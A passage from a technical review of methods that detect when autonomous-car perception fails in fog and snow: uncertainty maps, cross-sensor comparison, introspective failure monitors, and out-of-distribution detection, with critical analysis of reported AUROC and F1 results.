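The segmentation network's calibration error rose more than tenfold, whereas that of the YOLO detectors hardly changed in real fog and snow. One likely reason is that a segmentation network's calibration error is calculated over every pixel, so it includes missed objects, which a detector's leaves out. If the network labels a pedestrian as road with a confidence of 0.9, those pixels increase the error. But pedestrians cover few pixels, so the average mainly reflects roads, buildings and sky.

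The AUROC is more worrying because, in heavy weather, the ensemble's uncertainty was only slightly better than guessing at picking out unknown objects. A pixel map can therefore give an uncertainty value for every missed object and still not flag it.

Occupancy grids extend the map to three dimensions. They divide the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and a neural network predicts what each one contains. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) adds an uncertainty estimate to such a network. It compares the network's internal features for each voxel with those it produced on the training data, and treats unfamiliar features as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

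They tested it on nuScenes images with simulated corruptions, including fog, snow and missing cameras. In one test they corrupted the whole scene, and in another only the front camera. The AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separates corrupted data from clean data:

| Method | AUROC, whole scene | AUROC, affected region | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
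| Dropout, five runs | 0.63 | 0.51 | 2.11 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.70 | 0.55 | 2.11 |
| Comparison of features | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The new method performed best and added little run time. It often detected that something was wrong with the scene, but its AUROC of 0.58 for the affected region was barely better than chance, and a car needs the location to find a missed pedestrian. The test also measured only how well the method detected alterations to the images, so it doesn't show whether voxels with a missed object had higher uncertainty than other voxels in the same fog.

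More recent work uses voxel uncertainty to improve the grid. *VoxSAOR* (2026) models how a voxel's features change when objects hide each other or the estimated depth is wrong, and reports better predictions and calibration. A more accurate grid should miss fewer objects, but better accuracy does not by itself flag the ones still missed.

### Comparing frames and camera views

A detector often finds a car in one video frame and misses it in the next. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal et al., 2018) uses such inconsistencies to find missed cars without labels. A tracker estimates where each detected car should be in the current frame. If the detector reports no matching box there, the system records a suspected miss.

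The same idea works with two cameras mounted side by side. The system uses the shift between their images to transfer each detected car from the right image to the left one. If the left image has no matching box, the system again records a suspected miss. A small classifier then removes unlikely cases, based on features such as the suspected car's position and its overlap with other boxes.

Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the whole system on images from a computer game and tested it on real German drives from KITTI. The table gives the average precision for recognising which suspected misses were real:

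| Detector | Video frames, before filtering | Video frames, after filtering | Two cameras, before filtering | Two cameras, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

These scores cover only the suspected misses, which exclude any car that the detector never found in any frame or view, so 0.94 doesn't mean that the system found 94% of all missed cars. Adding the recognised misses to the detections raised the F1 score by 0.9 to 4.2 percentage points.

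For the RRC detector, the system flagged 1,335 misses by comparing video frames and 1,509 by comparing the two camera views. Only 493 misses appeared in both sets, so using both comparisons seems worthwhile.

In fog, Ramanagopal and colleagues' method could help with a car ahead that fades from view, because the tracker still has its last position. It can't help with a pedestrian who first appears at close range. The fog also affects both cameras, so both may miss the pedestrian. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot find objects the detector never detects. They tested it on cars in overcast and sunny weather, so it would need separate tests in fog and snow.

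### Comparing camera, lidar and radar

Different sensors should fail less often at the same time than two cameras. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes, and checked which of 187,544 real objects each one found. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the share of the camera's misses that the lidar detector found:

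| Objects | Both found | Only camera | Only lidar | Neither | Camera misses found by lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 36% |
| 0 to 10 m away | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 72% |
| 10 to 30 m away | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 54% |
| 30 to 50 m away | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 43% |
| Over 50 m away | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 24% |

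Disagreement between the camera and lidar detectors reveals many missed objects nearby but few at long range, where the car would have the most time to react. The detectors also tended to miss the same objects. The camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector 39.8%. If these misses were independent, 21% of objects would be missed by both, but the actual share was 31%.

Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather, which could raise or lower these figures. If snow covers only the camera, lidar may reveal more of the objects the camera misses. Dense fog affects both sensors, so they may miss more of the same objects, and radar should then be the better check. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes a system that keeps tracking objects by radar when the camera detects nothing. But its radar had considerable difficulty with pedestrians, especially when they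 were close together.

Radar can also supply a second occupancy grid. In *RadarGSOcc*, Goenawan, Paek and Kong (2026) compared grids from radar, camera and lidar on the K-Radar drives. They had no reliable labels for bad weather, so they measured how far the mix of predicted classes differed from the mix in normal weather in the same kind of environment. Radar's predictions stayed most consistent in rain, sleet and snow. But this measure is too coarse to find a single missing object, and it leaves out pedestrians. In normal weather, the radar grid improved mainly on large surfaces such as roads and vegetation, while vehicles remained difficult.

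Two sensors may disagree even when neither has missed an object, because one reported an object that doesn't exist or because they place the same object differently. If the camera and radar are misaligned by 1 degree, their positions for a pedestrian 50 m away differ by about 0.9 m, which is more than the pedestrian's width. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists misalignment combined with fog as a fault that prevents a car from matching objects across sensors.

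### Weighting sensors by their uncertainty

Many cars combine their sensors' outputs instead of only comparing them. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents UMoE, which uses uncertainty to weight each sensor's boxes. It runs a camera detector and a lidar detector ten times each with dropout and calculates the uncertainty of every box's class and position. Two small networks then convert these values into a comparable form, and a third calculates new confidence scores for each pair of camera and lidar boxes.

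The conversion matters because weather affects the two sensors' uncertainties differently. In dense fog, position uncertainty rose considerably for false camera detections but fell slightly for false lidar detections. Simply choosing the sensor with the lower uncertainty could therefore favour false lidar detections.

Lou and colleagues trained the system in clear weather and tested it on real recordings from Seeing Through Fog. These are the average precisions for cars of moderate difficulty:

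| Lidar detector | Weather | Without UMoE | With UMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Clear | 48.0 | 48.4 |
| SECOND | Dense fog | 31.9 | 35.5 |
| SECOND | Snow | 41.1 | 44.3 |
| PointPillars | Clear | 43.7 | 45.5 |
| PointPillars | Dense fog | 27.8 | 37.2 |
| PointPillars | Snow | 40.2 | 40.3 |

The gains in fog are encouraging, although the test set contained only 88 scenes with dense fog. The higher average precision could also have come from finding more cars, from giving false detections lower scores, or from both. Lou and colleagues suspect that the position uncertainty helped in dense fog by identifying false detections. The repeated runs slowed the camera detector from about 40 images per second to 6.

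UMoE can raise the score of a low-scoring box that one sensor produced, but it cannot create a box where neither sensor produced one. Lou and colleagues say UMoE may offer little improvement when all sensors fail.

Newer systems weight their sensors before they produce any bounding boxes. *WeatherOcc3D* (Doruk, Hussein and Ates, 2026) estimates visibility and illumination, then relies more on the camera in clear daylight and more on lidar on rainy nights. This can make an occupancy grid more accurate, but relying more on one sensor doesn't warn that perception has failed. In a fusion method by Cao and colleagues, for example, the camera and lidar weights always add up to 1, so weights of 0.5 each could mean that the sensors are equally good or equally useless.

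### A pedestrian in fog

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands 45 m ahead of a car, in fog with a visibility of 50 m. With the brightness values used earlier for a dark car, the pedestrian differs from the road by only about 7 of 255 brightness steps in the camera image. Less than 0.5% of the lidar's light survives the trip to the pedestrian and back. The camera and lidar detectors report nothing, but the radar still receives an echo.

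The table compares this case with two others in the same fog. The numbers are invented, and the camera map covers the area 30 to 50 m ahead:

| Method | Radar detects the pedestrian | Radar misses the pedestrian too | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of camera boxes | No box | No box | No box |
| Best discarded camera candidate | Score of 0.03 | Score of 0.03 | Score of 0.03 |
| Camera map, probability of an undetected pedestrian | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
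| Earlier frames and second camera | No suspected miss | No suspected miss | No suspected miss |
| Comparison of camera and radar | Warning at 45 m | No warning | No warning |
| Weighted fusion, extended to radar | Object at 45 m | No object | No object |

If the radar detects the pedestrian, its disagreement with the camera gives a warning and a location. At 30 mph on a dry road, a car needs about 26 m to stop, so the warning comes in time. But radar detects pedestrians much less reliably than it detects cars, and it can report objects that aren't there. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains a pedestrian the camera missed, the radar finds half of these pedestrians, and it reports a false object in 1% of the other frames. Then only about 5% of the warnings are correct. A car could respond by slowing down gently and waiting for more radar scans, but it could hardly make an emergency stop for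 every warning.

If the radar misses the pedestrian too, every method gives the same output as on an empty road. The map's 1.6% can still be useful if it is higher than in clear weather, because it indicates that fog has made undetected pedestrians more likely, although it doesn't reveal this one. To learn this, the network needs foggy training images with labels for pedestrians who are invisible in them. Such labels are hard to obtain because annotators can't see the pedestrians either. A network trained only on clear images might treat the grey area as empty road and give a probability close to zero.

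The car can also estimate how likely it would be to detect an object at a given place, whether or not one is there. Cao and colleagues built a map that predicts the recall of the camera and lidar detectors from the distance, the direction and the local density of lidar points. In their data, at least one of the two detectors found about 95% of objects within 10 m, but only about 42% beyond 50 m. A car could use such a map to choose a speed that lets it stop within the area where it detects objects reliably. Cao and colleagues used their map to improve sensor fusion and did not include weather, so engineers would have to fit and test it on recordings of fog and snow before using it this way.

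## Can a second network predict that the detector has missed something?

A car can estimate how likely it is to miss objects from their distance and direction, and also from its detector's activations, the intermediate numbers that the detector computes from an image or lidar scan. Researchers train a second network to recognise when these activations resemble those from earlier frames in which the detector missed someone, so it can flag a likely miss without having to find the missed pedestrian. They call this introspection, which Yatbaz, Woodman and Dianati define as continuously monitoring a perception system for wrong decisions while it runs.

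The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train the detector, then freeze it so that it no longer changes.
2. Run it on labelled frames that it did not train on.
3. Compare its boxes with the hand-drawn ones, and label each frame as a failure or not.
4. Train a small network, the monitor, to predict this label from the detector's activations.
5. In the car, where there are no hand-drawn boxes, run the monitor alongside the detector and warn when the predicted probability of a failure exceeds a limit.

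The definition of a failure in step 3 largely determines what the monitor learns.

### Predicting a frame's accuracy

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, computed the mAP of each frame separately and counted a frame as a failure if its mAP fell below a chosen limit. Their monitor used the last layer of the detector's backbone, the part that turns pixels into feature maps. It took the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each map and predicted the label from these numbers. They tested it with a smaller and a larger version of Faster R-CNN and compared it with two simple signals. These are the AUROC values:

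| Signal | KITTI, smaller | KITTI, larger | BDD100K, smaller | BDD100K, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence score | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Number of boxes | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Monitor using activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

An AUROC of 0.11 means that the ranking is almost always the wrong way round, so a simple signal with that score can still be useful, even though the monitor seems far better. Rahman and colleagues expected crowded frames to fail more often, but on KITTI, frames with few boxes did. Reversing the box-count ranking would give AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.89, so for the larger detector, counting boxes would have beaten the trained monitor. On BDD100K, the reversed count would reach only about 0.64, and the monitor did add information.

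Labels based on mAP can also hide dangerous misses. Suppose a detector finds the only pedestrian in a frame and eight of ten cars, with no false detections. The average precision is 1 for pedestrians and about 0.8 for cars, so the mAP is about 0.9 and the frame counts as a success, even if one of the missed cars is directly ahead.

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, describe a similar case in which a detector overlooked a cyclist in a frame labelled as a success. Their monitor keeps the individual values in the last layer's feature maps instead of averaging them, and zeroes the weakest 75–90%. Its AUROC is hard to interpret without the definition of failure, as is true of any AUROC. With YOLOv8 on KITTI, it was 0.95 when failure meant an mAP below 0.4, but 0.64 when the threshold was 0.7.

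### Predicting a missed object

Later monitors mostly use a more direct label, under which a frame is a failure if the detector missed at least one object. Keser and Knoll use it in *LFA*, published in June 2026. The name stands for Layer Feature Attention, because the monitor uses four layers of the backbone instead of one. Early layers contain fine detail, which may help with small or partly hidden objects, while later layers describe larger parts of the scene. LFA works as follows:

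1. Average each feature map into a single number. The four layers then give lists of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers.
2. Convert the four lists to the same length.
3. Combine them with attention, a calculation that learns how much weight to give each layer.
4. Pass the result to a small classifier, which estimates the probability that the detector missed something.

The calculation takes less than a millisecond. Keser and Knoll compared LFA with a monitor built on the detector's confidence scores and two that use only the last layer, one of them the pruning method from Yatbaz and colleagues. These are the AUROC values:

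| Monitor | KITTI, DETR | KITTI, Faster R-CNN | BDD100K, DETR | BDD100K, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.854 | 0.735 | 0.798 | 0.701 |
| Last layer | 0.891 | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.697 |
| Last layer, pruned | 0.887 | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.699 |
| LFA | 0.912 | 0.842 | 0.805 | 0.716 |

LFA performed best in every column. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, most of its advantage over a single layer came simply from using four layers, since weighting them equally raised the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.820.

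On the larger and more varied BDD100K, the advantage almost disappears. With Faster R-CNN, out of 1,000 pairs of one failed and one successful frame, LFA would give the failed frame the higher warning value in about 716, and the monitor built on scores would do so in about 701. Keser and Knoll don't report how much these results vary between training runs, so chance could account for part of the difference. At best, the activations added very little to the scores that the detector already outputs.

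There is some doubt about which input the baseline used. Keser and Knoll describe it as using only confidence scores, but attribute it to Rahman and colleagues, whose monitor used averaged activations. If Keser and Knoll rebuilt that monitor, the comparison doesn't show how well confidence scores alone would perform.

### A monitor that always warns

*LFA* also reports F1, the combination of precision and recall, now applied to warnings instead of boxes. With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, LFA caught 97% of the failures and its F1 was 0.81. That sounds good, but F1 can be high for a monitor that has learned nothing. If a share p of the frames contains a miss, a monitor that warns on every frame has a recall of 1 and a precision of p:

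F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

At p = 2/3 this gives 0.80.

Keser and Knoll don't state p, but their results limit it. If r is the share of failures caught, the precision of the warnings is:

precision = F1 × r / (2r − F1)

For LFA with Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the precision is 0.805 × 0.969 / (1.938 − 0.805) = 0.69. A monitor that is better than guessing has a precision above the share of frames that contained a miss, so that share was at most 69%.

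The AUROC provides a lower limit. It is the area under a curve of r against the false alarm rate a. Such a curve normally bulges upwards, and the area is then at least (1 + r − a) / 2. The false alarm rate must therefore be at least 1 + r − 2 × AUROC, and together with the precision this gives a minimum for p. All four monitors watched the same frames, so the tightest limits apply to each of them:

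| Data and detector | Failures LFA caught | F1 of LFA | Frames with a miss (inferred) | F1 of always warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 79% | 0.88 | 82% to 94% | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 80% | 0.70 | 29% to 54% | 0.46 to 0.70 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 87% | 0.88 | 70% to 89% | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 97% | 0.81 | 59% to 69% | 0.74 to 0.82 |

KITTI with Faster R-CNN is the only case in which LFA's F1 matches or exceeds that of constant warnings over the whole range. On BDD100K, LFA could be slightly better or slightly worse than constant warnings. The first row deserves little weight because Keser and Knoll write that DETR failed on few KITTI frames, but their figures imply that it failed on most.

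In practice, the F1 of 0.81 comes with many false warnings. If 667 of 1,000 BDD100K frames contain a miss, LFA catches 646 of them but also warns on about 292 of the 333 frames without one. Only 62 frames get no warning, so a car that slowed down at every warning would drive slowly almost all the time. Even among those 62 frames, 21 contain a miss.

F1 still has some use when failures are rare. In the test of TRIM, the lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, 15% of frames contained a miss, so warning on every frame would give an F1 of only 0.26. This calculation doesn't apply to their camera study, where they averaged F1 over failures and successes.

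### Monitors for lidar detectors

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, trained monitors for two lidar detectors, again counting a failure as at least one missed object. Monitors that used activations from the middle of the backbone reached an AUROC of 0.93 on nuScenes and 0.84 on KITTI, compared with 0.89 and 0.80 for those that used the last layer. The last layer may do worse because its lower resolution blurs the few lidar points on a distant pedestrian.

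The result of 0.93 is much higher than anything LFA achieved on BDD100K, but it covers misses anywhere around the car. In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) counted only misses near the car, and TRIM uses a narrower corridor. All three studies tested the detector CenterPoint on nuScenes:

| Area in which a miss counts | AUROC |
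|---|---|
| Anywhere around the car | 0.93 |
| An ellipse reaching 30 m ahead, 20 m behind and 10 m to each side | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| A corridor reaching 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to each side | 0.70 |

The studies also differ in their monitors, their test frames and how closely a box must fit, so the area may not explain the whole decline. But the number of objects probably explains part of it. A detector that had a 10% chance of missing each object, independently of the others, would miss at least one in 19% of frames with two objects and in 88% of frames with twenty. When every object counts, a monitor can therefore reach a high AUROC just by recognising crowded scenes. Almost every frame had only one or two objects inside the ellipse, so recognising crowded scenes would help much less there.

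TRIM's results are consistent with this. In its test, a baseline that warned when the detector's highest confidence score was low had an AUROC of 0.44, worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so more chances for at least one high score.

This shortcut could be dangerous in fog. If a monitor has learned to predict failures in crowded frames but not in empty ones, fog that hides most of the cars could make the frame look empty and keep the monitor from raising an alert.

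### Unfamiliar data and unfamiliar weather

A monitor learns from the failures in its training data, so it may not recognise those caused by new conditions. The camera study by Yatbaz and colleagues tested this by training monitors on KITTI and using them on BDD100K, and the reverse. The table gives the AUROC of two methods, first when the training and test frames came from the same data set and then when they did not:

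| Test data and detector | Averaged activations, same data | Averaged activations, other data | Pruned activations, same data | Pruned activations, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, FCOS | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| BDD100K, FCOS | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
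| BDD100K, YOLOv8 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

On unfamiliar data, most of these monitors were little better than guessing. Some gave nearly the same answer for every frame. With FCOS as the detector, the pruned monitor trained on KITTI caught every failure on BDD100K, but its AUROC was 0.50, the same as if it had warned on every frame. Another monitor, which used unpruned activations and was trained on BDD100K, missed 99.9% of the failures on KITTI.

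Rahman and colleagues had found better results with averaged activations. In the transfer from BDD100K to KITTI, the AUROC was 0.70 for the smaller detector and 0.59 for the larger one, but in the transfer from KITTI to BDD100K it was 0.86 and 0.83. KITTI contains only daytime drives, while BDD100K includes rain and darkness, so the second transfer is the closest the driving studies come to a weather test.

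However, the monitor may simply have recognised the type of scene. Rahman and colleagues also trained a monitor on features from a separate network that classifies places and has no access to the detector. With the smaller detector, this monitor scored 0.84 on BDD100K, almost as high as the one using the detector's activations. With the larger detector it scored only 0.64, so scene type can't be the whole explanation.

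No published study appears to have trained a miss predictor on clear-weather driving data and then tested it on data from real fog or snow. For lidar detectors, even tests on a second data set seem to be lacking. Yatbaz and colleagues list such a test as future work in both their study of lidar layers and their study of TRIM. A summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, reports an AUROC of up to 0.958 on nuScenes for a lidar monitor from the EVENTS project. The project tested other components, such as radar, in bad weather, but the summary gives no weather result for the monitor.

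The only direct test in unfamiliar weather uses everyday photographs. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to recognise images in which YOLOv8 misses a person. It has access to the detector's activations and to the output of DINO, a large general-purpose image network. Two small networks convert these into lists of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂, and the monitor computes their similarity:

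similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| × |e₂|)

Training makes the similarity high for images in which the detector found everyone and low for the others. The monitor rejects an image if the similarity falls below a limit, which Zimmermann and colleagues set for a false alarm rate of 5% on familiar images. They then used the same limit on photographs of rain, snow and fog, and measured the detector's recall for people in the images that remained:

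| | Familiar images | Rain, snow and fog |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for people, all images | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Recall for people, accepted images | 84.5% | 71.4% |
| Reduction in the share of people missed | 57% | 16% |

The monitor still helped in bad weather, but much less. The detector found about 71% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with about 66% before filtering. With a monitor that relied on DINO alone, the detector found 65.2%, slightly fewer than with no monitor. With one that measured only how unfamiliar the activations were, without any failure labels, it found 68.3%.

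Adding a second image network, DINO, is sensible because the detector's activations may contain no trace of the missed person. The camera study by Yatbaz and colleagues shows this problem in a dimly lit street, where Faster R-CNN missed a cyclist and pedestrians in the dark areas and the monitor reported no failure. But DINO can't recover a person completely hidden by fog either, and it requires considerable extra computation.

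Training the monitor on labelled failures in fog and snow should help. But the labels would again leave out objects that annotators couldn't see, and a monitor trained on them could learn to classify the densest fog as safe.

### What a car can do with the warning

These monitors warn that the detector has probably missed something, but they don't show where it is. The car therefore can't steer around the object or distinguish a pedestrian on the road from a parked car behind a fence. Yatbaz and colleagues propose two responses in their study of misses near the car. A system with a backup driver can prompt the driver to take over, and one without can perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping.

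Limiting the monitor to an elliptical area makes its warnings more useful, since a miss there is likely to affect the planned path. The ellipse reaches 30 m ahead, slightly more than the 26 m a car needs to stop from 30 mph on a dry road. On a wet road the car needs about 51 m, so the ellipse would have to grow with the stopping distance.

The car's response to a warning also has to suit the monitor's error rate. TRIM can catch half of the failures at a false alarm rate of 24%. On its test frames, a warning then raises the probability of a miss from 15% to 27%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 11%. At the test's rate of two frames per second, the car would get a false alarm about every two seconds. It could not reasonably brake hard or call the driver each time, but it could drive a little slower and keep more distance while warnings are frequent, or check the radar data for weak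 echoes.

An earlier warning would leave more time to react. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained a version of TRIM to predict failures 1.5 seconds ahead, the AUROC was 0.687, almost the same as the 0.692 for detecting failures in the current frame. But a car that the detector misses now is often still missed 1.5 seconds later, so the monitor may only be detecting failures that have already begun. To show that it can give advance warning, researchers would have to test it on frames in which the detector still finds every object.

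## Can the car recognise weather its detector cannot handle?

Monitors that predict missed detections are trained on labelled failures, and few training sets contain many failures in snow or fog. Out-of-distribution detection doesn't need such labels. It compares each new image or lidar scan with the detector's training data and warns when the difference is large. Because it checks the input, it can react to dense fog even when the detector reports nothing. However, it only flags unusual conditions, some of which the detector may handle well.

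### Distance from the training data

Comparing raw pixels is of little use, because even two clear photographs of different streets differ in almost every pixel. Most methods therefore pass the image through a neural network and compare its features, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that summarise the image. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features are from those of the training images:

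D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the list of features for the new image, and μ is the average list over the training images. The covariance matrix C records how much each feature varies in training and which features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each feature's difference from its average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root.

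Suppose two features both average 10 in training, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image with values of 14 and 10 has a distance of 2, while an image with values of 10 and 12 has a distance of 4. The second image is closer to the average in absolute terms but more unusual, because the second feature varies less in training.

Clear-weather images may form several clusters, such as motorways and narrow streets. A Gaussian mixture describes them with several averages and covariance matrices. Another option is to measure the distance to the nearest training images. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, tested both methods on features from a segmentation network trained on the clear German street photographs in Cityscapes. They also tested the network's own uncertainty, averaged over all pixels. These are the AUROC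 values for separating other images from Cityscapes:

| Test images | Gaussian mixture | Nearest neighbours | Mean uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (real fog, night, rain and snow) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.30 |
| Cityscapes with simulated rain | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.45 |
| Cityscapes with simulated fog | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.50 |
| A2D2 (other German drives) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

The network's mean uncertainty failed to flag real bad weather. Its AUROC was 0.30, which means it tended to be lower in bad weather than on clear days. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that averaging hides the changes in uncertainty, and that uncertainty responds better to small unknown objects than to a change across the whole image.

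The two distance methods separated ACDC almost perfectly, but they separated A2D2 just as well, so they may have detected a different camera or region instead of the weather. Simulated fog is a fairer test because it is added to the same photographs, and the AUROC there was only about 0.85.

### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on the same clear images as the detector. It learns to rebuild familiar scenes, and a large error on a new image suggests that the image is unusual:

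reconstruction error = (1/n) × Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here n is the number of pixel values, xᵢ is an original value and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt one. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a typical deviation of 0.05 gives an error of 0.0025. If snowflakes add fine detail that the autoencoder cannot reproduce, the deviation might rise to 0.15 and the error to 0.0225, nine times as much.

Dense fog could instead lower the error, because it removes detail and a nearly uniform grey image is easy to rebuild. With a typical deviation of 0.02, the error would be 0.0004, so the monitor would rate the fog as more familiar than a clear street. An engineer could also set a minimum for the error, but a plain wall or an empty motorway might then trigger the alarm.

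The compressed list can also serve as a set of features, but it worked poorly when Keser, Orhan and colleagues tested it in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Cityscapes and measured how unusual the compressed lists were. For simulated rain, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63, little better than guessing. The test used the features, not the reconstruction error, but it suggests that a network trained on one modest set of street images learns too little about what matters in them.

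### Foundation models as weather monitors

Keser and colleagues got much better results with vision foundation models, large image networks trained on very broad collections of pictures. These networks need no information about the detector. The team fitted a normalizing flow to the networks' features for the clear training images. The flow is itself a network that converts the features into a simple bell-shaped distribution, which let the team calculate how probable the features of any new image were.

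Few such tests use real weather. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that most studies of distribution shift add artificial disturbances to images or use a simulator. Keser and colleagues used both simulated fog and the real conditions in ACDC. For the real conditions, they took the clear images from ACDC as well, so the monitor could not succeed just by recognising a new region.

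They set the limit so that the monitor accepted 95% of clear images, which means a false alarm on 5% of them. The table gives the share of bad-weather images that the monitor then failed to flag, for one version of each foundation model:

| Model | Light simulated fog | Dense simulated fog | Real fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 36% | 0% | 8% | 2% | 35% | 4% |
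| CLIP | 67% | 21% | 4% | 23% | 22% | 3% |
| DINO | 52% | 9% | 35% | 27% | 58% | 34% |
| DINOv2 | 83% | 54% | 46% | 31% | 58% | 28% |

With Grounding DINO, the AUROC was 0.98 for real fog, 0.99 for night and snow, and 0.89 for rain. Rain was probably harder because many of ACDC's rain images show wet roads after the rain instead of falling drops. The same monitor missed nothing in simulated rain with drops on the lens.

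The choice of model matters, and a newer or larger one isn't necessarily better. On a data-centre graphics card, Grounding DINO processed about 16 full-size images per second and CLIP about 31. That is fast enough for a monitor, since weather rarely changes within a second, but the car needs extra hardware to run the models.

A false alarm rate of 5% would be a nuisance if the car reacted to every frame, but it can combine evidence over time instead. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) tests this with a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera. Its network was trained only on clear mornings, and as day turned to night, the aircraft eventually ran off the runway. The paper's monitor detected the change and warned before the failure in all 100 trials, while one older method missed the change in 34 trials and another missed it in one. The unfamiliar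 condition caused the failure in this experiment, but unfamiliar conditions don't always cause failures on the road.

### Scoring a degraded lidar

Lidar scans can be compared with clear-weather scans in a similar way. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, describes a method based on DeepSAD, short for Deep Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection:

1. Convert the scan into a flat image that shows the intensity of each reflection.
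2. Pass the image through a network that turns it into a point in an abstract space. Training places normal scans close to a common centre.
3. Use the distance from the centre as the degradation score.

On simulated drives, this score had a rank correlation of up to 0.82 with rainfall intensity, where 1 would mean that heavier rain always gave a higher score. According to the survey, the method should also work for snow and fog, but this result covers only rain.

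A single score for the whole scan doesn't show which part of the view is affected. *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) scores each lidar point to distinguish points caused by rain, snow, fog or spray from those on solid objects. A car could use these scores to find the direction in which spray from a lorry is disturbing the scan. However, if fog absorbs the light reflected from a pedestrian, there is no point to score.

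According to *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023), which calls for thorough studies on real roads, most lidar methods for classifying weather have been trained and run on recordings from weather chambers. Chamber recordings often show a fixed scene with a few vehicles and mannequins, so a network may learn how fog changes that scene and then misjudge an open road, where few reflections come back even in clear air.

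Even an accurate degradation score measures only how badly the sensor is affected, and the detector may still work well. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) points out that many commonly studied forms of lidar degradation don't always lead to a safety-critical failure. On the snowy drives that Yang and Bos analysed, a score based on the number of snow points would have indicated growing danger while detection improved.

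### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should test monitors on whether they catch a network's errors. They call the inputs that a network handles correctly its scope. An image can differ from the training data and still be in scope, as when a detector finds every car in its first snowfall. An image can also resemble the training data but be out of scope, as when a detector trained on many evening drives misses a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. A monitor that flags images unlike the training data would raise a false alarm in the first case and give no warning in the second.

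One of their examples shows how large the gap can be. An image classifier labelled 93.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When Guérin and colleagues made the pictures brighter in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Suppose a monitor perfectly separates 1,000 brightened pictures from 1,000 ordinary ones, giving an AUROC of 1. Its performance at catching errors would be:

| Brightening | Errors in all 2,000 pictures | Errors caught | Warnings that are right |
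|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 259 | 76% | 20% |
| Moderate | 511 | 88% | 45% |
| Strong | 684 | 91% | 62% |

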